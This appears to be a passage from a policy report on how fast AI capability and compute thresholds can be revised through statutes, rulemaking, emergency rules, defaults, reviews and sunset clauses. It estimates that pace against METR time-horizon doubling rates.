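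An agency can skip some or all of these steps for "good cause", for example if the delay would harm the public. In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security used this exception to waive the usual 30-day wait for a rule on selling advanced AI chips to China. When Congress grants an agency the power to make rules, it can also shorten the procedure or set a deadline for the final rule.

Few available examples involve changing an AI threshold, so the table uses the nearest case for each instrument. The last column shows how much a measure of AI capability would grow in that time if it doubled every four months.

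| Instrument | Time taken | Growth in the measure |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | About 18.5 months, from the New York legislature's first approval of the RAISE Act to the date the amended act takes effect | About 25-fold |
| Notice-and-comment rule | About 12 months for California's latest driverless car rules | 8-fold |
| Interim or emergency rule | Days or weeks, if the agency can show good cause | Up to about 1.2-fold in a month |
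| EU delegated act | Three to six months for objections, after the Commission has drafted and adopted the act | About 1.7- to 2.8-fold |
| Formal standard | About 43 months, from the Commission's request for AI Act standards to their target date | About 1,700-fold |
| Company policy | One day for OpenAI to act on its Astra results, under a threshold it already had | Almost none |

Growth over t months is a factor of 2^(t/4). An 18-month rulemaking spans 4.5 doublings, or about 23-fold growth, while a six-month one spans 1.5 doublings, or about 2.8-fold growth. Cutting a year from the procedure therefore reduces the growth factor eightfold. The figure for standards mainly shows that extending such a trend over several years gives unreliable results.

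The four-month assumption comes from research on time horizons. METR defines a model's time horizon as the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, METR estimated that time horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every seven months since 2019. AISI later put the doubling time at 4.2 months, using tasks that models complete 80% of the time. Over 18 months, time horizons would grow about sixfold with a doubling time of seven months and about 71-fold with one of 89 days.

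Suppose the best model has a time horizon of 16 hours, or two working days, when an agency proposes a rule. If that horizon doubles every four months, the best model 18 months later could do tasks that take a person about 360 hours, or nine working weeks. The agency would then learn little from tests designed around two-day tasks. METR had this problem in May 2026, when it warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because it had too few long tasks.

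Time horizon is only an indirect measure of danger. A longer one suggests that a model can carry out more of a complicated project without help, which matters for cyberattacks. But METR's tasks mostly involve software, so they provide little evidence about whether a model could help someone make a pathogen. They also have clear goals and no defender trying to stop the model. The measure leaves out safeguards and access, even though a model that only 20 vetted firms can use poses a different risk from the same model with published weights.

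A model with twice the time horizon is not necessarily twice as dangerous. It could be no more dangerous, or much more dangerous if the extra hours let it finish an attack that it previously could not. How useful the 50% success rate is also depends on the setting. An accountant could not rely on a system that failed half the time, but it might still be very useful to a criminal who can try 100 targets.

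The 23-fold figure also overstates how quickly a good capability threshold goes out of date. If the law restricts any model that can take over a defended company network, the threshold stays right as models improve, and more models will cross it, as legislators intended. Compute thresholds do go out of date, though perhaps more slowly than the figure suggests. If training became three times as efficient each year, a compute threshold would be about five times too high after 18 months.

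Speed matters most when testers discover a danger that the rules do not cover. An agency then needs to act within days, and ordinary rulemaking is much too slow. A legislature can give the agency an emergency power for such cases without letting it change every threshold that quickly.

### Default figures, reviews and expiry dates

A default figure applies until the agency sets its own. SB 1047 and Biden's order both used 10^26 operations as the default. A default lets a law take effect immediately, but it can last much longer than planned. Biden's figure, for example, is now in two state laws.

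Whoever benefits from the default has a reason to delay its replacement. If the default covers few models, developers can stay exempt longer by slowing the agency down with objections and lawsuits. If it covers many, they have a reason to help the agency finish. The default should therefore be somewhat stricter than the rule legislators expect the agency to adopt, but not so strict that it overwhelms small companies or the agency's staff.

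Mandatory reviews make an agency look at its thresholds even when nobody is pressing it to. Many commenters on the draft by Bommasani and colleagues stressed that thresholds have to change with the technology. But a fixed schedule is a poor way to decide when to change them. If a capability measure doubles every four months, it grows eightfold between annual reviews and 64-fold between reviews two years apart, the longest gap the FRONTIER Act would allow. If progress slowed, annual reviews might be a waste of time.

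Legislators could also require a review when certain events occur, such as when most new models pass a test, so that it no longer distinguishes between them, or when a model below the compute threshold matches the dangerous abilities of one above it. The agency should have to publish its decision, with reasons, by a fixed date. Otherwise the review may achieve as little as the presidents' reports to Congress on computer exports. A review also achieves little if the agency can respond in only one direction, as under the FRONTIER Act, which lets it adjust only upward.

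A sunset clause makes a law or rule expire on a set date unless somebody renews it. It can remove a bad threshold that would otherwise survive because nobody bothered to repeal it. But a sunset clause on a whole staged-release statute would be dangerous, because renewal would need a new bill. A president who disliked the scheme could end it by vetoing the bill, and opponents in Congress could end it by preventing a vote. Automatic renewal, which the EU chose for the Commission's power over the compute threshold, avoids this problem.

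Sunset clauses are more useful for emergency rules. A statute could let an agency tighten a release condition immediately, with the change lapsing unless the agency completes the normal procedure within 180 days. The agency could act on a dangerous test result the same week, but it would soon have to show its evidence and answer its critics. Since a full rulemaking may take longer than 180 days, the statute should allow an extension if the agency publishes new evidence that the danger remains. It should allow only one, because repeated extensions would let the agency avoid public comment altogether.
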